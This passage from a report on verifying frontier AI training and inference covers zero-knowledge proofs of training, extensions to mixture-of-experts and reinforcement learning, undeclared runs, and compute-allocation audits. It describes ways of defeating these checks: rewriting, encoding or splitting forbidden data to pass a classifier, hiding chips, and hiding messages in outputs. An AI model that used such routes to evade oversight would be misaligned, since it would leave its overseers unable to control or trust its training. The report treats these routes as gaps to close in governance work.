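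Deciding what the classifier should flag is harder. A trainer that knows the classifier can rewrite forbidden texts until they pass, perhaps by translating them, encoding them or splitting the information among several documents. The auditor could keep the classifier secret until the trainer has committed to its dataset, but then an honest trainer wouldn't know exactly which texts to leave out. As a compromise, the auditor could publish the rule and a practice classifier, then test the dataset with a different classifier.

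Hidden meaning of this kind doesn't change the size of the model, the number of steps or the traffic between machines. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore expect that checking subtle content rules would take closer to 500 full-step challenges. Even that would only show that the trainer used the data it committed to, so every proof will pass if the committed dataset contains forbidden content that the classifier can't recognize.

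### Training that the design does not cover

The June 2026 design covers only the initial training of dense models in one data center. Its designers chose this case because it is the simplest, uses the most compute, and is the starting point for every later stage. But they write that frontier models increasingly depend on mixture-of-experts architectures and reinforcement learning, and are increasingly trained across several data centers.

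In a **mixture-of-experts** model, a small network called a router scores groups of weights, called experts, and sends each token to the highest-scoring ones. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion for each token. If a router must choose two of four experts with scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, the proof has to show that it picked the second and fourth. The specification also has to include a rule for ties, and the trainer has to commit to all these choices at every step. The choices determine which data each machine sends, which makes it harder to match the tap's record to the trainer's.

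Checks on compute limits should be easier to extend to mixture-of-experts models than full verification. If every token uses the same number of equally large experts, a training step takes the same amount of compute whichever experts the router picks.

In **reinforcement learning**, the model generates answers, receives a score for each and trains on the results. The trainer can't commit to this data in advance because it doesn't exist yet. It can commit to the questions and the random seeds, and later prove that the committed model would have produced the recorded answers. It also has to commit to a scoring method. A program that tests whether code runs correctly can go straight into the specification, but if another model gives the scores, that model needs its own verified training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and coding tasks that a fixed program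 can score.

A compute limit also has to include the compute used to generate answers. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, compared with six for training on it. If a trainer generates four answers for every one it trains on, generation takes eight operations for every six of training, and a counter that covers only training steps misses 57% of the compute.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effects of a shift toward inference computing depend crucially on where developers use it. Regulators face different problems when it serves customers than when a lab uses it internally to train the next model. A limit on initial training alone would cover neither use.

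If a training run spans several data centers, the auditor would need taps at every site and a way to combine their records despite differences in clocks and network delays. Some links may belong to other companies, and one site might be dishonest. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes an extreme case, Covenant 72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that about 20 participants trained together. Each participant used eight GPUs, and anyone could join without approval, so the auditor would have had no single trainer to deal with. The run used about 1.1 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That is about 5% of the EU's threshold, so such projects are not yet an easy way to avoid it.

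Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say all three extensions can be added without a new design. That seems right for mixture-of-experts models, where the router performs ordinary calculations. The claim is more optimistic for reinforcement learning, which requires the auditor to verify training and inference together. Until someone builds the extensions, the design can't check the complete training of most models a frontier rule would target.

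### Runs that nobody declares

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking declared uses of computing and ruling out undeclared ones. Even a perfect proof of a training run does only the first. If a country owns 100,000 AI chips and proves every step of a run on 16,384 of them, the auditor still can't tell from the proof what the other 83,616 were used for, or whether the country has hidden more.

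The declared run may not account for all of its chips' capacity either. At 400 trillion operations per second, an H100 works at about 40% of its theoretical maximum. Much of the rest is unusable because chips spend time waiting for data, but an auditor can't assume that all of it is unusable.

*AI 2040*, a plan by the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China, would concentrate chips at sites that the other side can inspect, to help rule out undeclared runs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at such sites. If a country owned two million chips as fast as an H100, the remaining 1.5% would still be 30,000 chips, enough to repeat the 67-day Llama run in about 37 days.

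Human inspectors could help close this gap. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. These inspections could begin without new cryptography. But the inspectors would see many of the secrets that zero-knowledge proofs are meant to protect, and they could not search buildings they didn't know about.

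### Whether to verify inference first

In late 2026, researchers disagreed about whether to verify inference or training first. With inference-only verification, the auditor checks that monitored chips run only approved, finished models. This could support a pause on all training. With training verification, the auditor checks that training stays within agreed limits. *AI 2040* proposes starting with inference and adding verified training later.

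Inference is much easier to check than training. To repeat one answer, the auditor's machine needs the approved weights, which never change, and a prompt that may be only a few kilobytes long. To repeat a training step for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, it needs about 4 terabytes of weights and optimizer state, which change at every step. The parties to an agreement could also restrict the connections between servers. At 10 megabytes per second, a server would need about 28 hours to send a one-byte update for each of a trillion weights, but it could still send text to customers.

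The tools for checking inference may also arrive sooner. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology in *AI 2040* would take one to two years to prepare, compared with three years for a proof of concept of the training design. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, a system for proving that a response came from a particular committed model. Anthropic mentions that it could be used to check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

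*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) argues that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, because nobody could verify what they were doing. A shutdown would hurt everyone who uses AI until inference checks allowed the data centers to turn back on.

Lui (2026) warns in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* against putting most technical and political effort into inference-only verification. Lui supports continued work on inference and accepts that training is arguably harder to verify. But unlike inference-only verification, training verification would allow some training to continue. This could matter a lot in negotiations, since a government that rejects a complete pause on training might accept a limit.

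It is also uncertain whether inference checks will work well enough. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three ways these checks might substantially slow training: accounting for more than 95% of the computation, wiping the computers' memory every few minutes, or recomputing outputs strictly enough to leave almost no room for hidden messages. Its author knew of no prototype that had achieved any of them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI while it is in use. Fifteen could build on technology already in commercial production, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that wanted to cheat.

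Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference. An approved model could generate practice answers on monitored chips, which would look like ordinary inference, while hidden chips trained another model on those answers. In the earlier example, where four answers are generated for each one used, the monitored chips would do 57% of the computation without training any model.

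Starting with inference makes sense if governments want a pause soon. But if they expect to replace the pause with limits, they need to fund research on verifying training before the pause begins, because that research will take years.

The two approaches can share much of their equipment. Cankaya intends the same taps, random checks and isolated computers to distinguish inference from training and to confirm that only approved models are running. *AI 2040* might not need zero-knowledge proofs of training. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan would make research at frontier training centers public, including model designs and training methods, and only the centers that serve customers would stay private. An auditor could then replay training steps openly. Zero-knowledge proofs would matter more under an agreement that let developers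 keep their methods secret.

### What governments could agree to check

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would require major new infrastructure. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious and doesn't present any method as ready for a treaty. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and finds that the available methods differ in maturity. Finding arrangements that are practical and acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing, and discussions with governments and companies.

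Reports on how companies use their chips might be an easier place to start. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that frontier companies regularly report how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are used as reported, and that the company isn't secretly using others.

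Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a system in which a company would log every job with its GPU-hours, chip type and time. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and data. AI systems and people would then separate research that makes models more capable from all other jobs. The company might publish a summary every two weeks, showing, for example, that 64% of its compute went to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers.

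A verified training run would give the auditor solid evidence for one entry in this log. The auditor could compare the computing the run needed with the GPU-hours in the log. Random replays could provide similar evidence for smaller jobs, for example by checking that an entry labeled as a safety test wasn't really training.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think stricter auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. For a company with 300,000 GPUs, that would be 18,000 GPUs, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Some of the error would come from judging how to label experiments that improve both safety and capabilities, which no proof about the arithmetic can settle.

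Lifland also argues that limiting training runs alone would not be enough. If researchers kept finding better methods during a delay, the next approved run could bring a sudden jump in capability. To prevent this, a regulator would also have to limit the thousands of small experiments between large runs, which are the least practical to audit in detail one by one.
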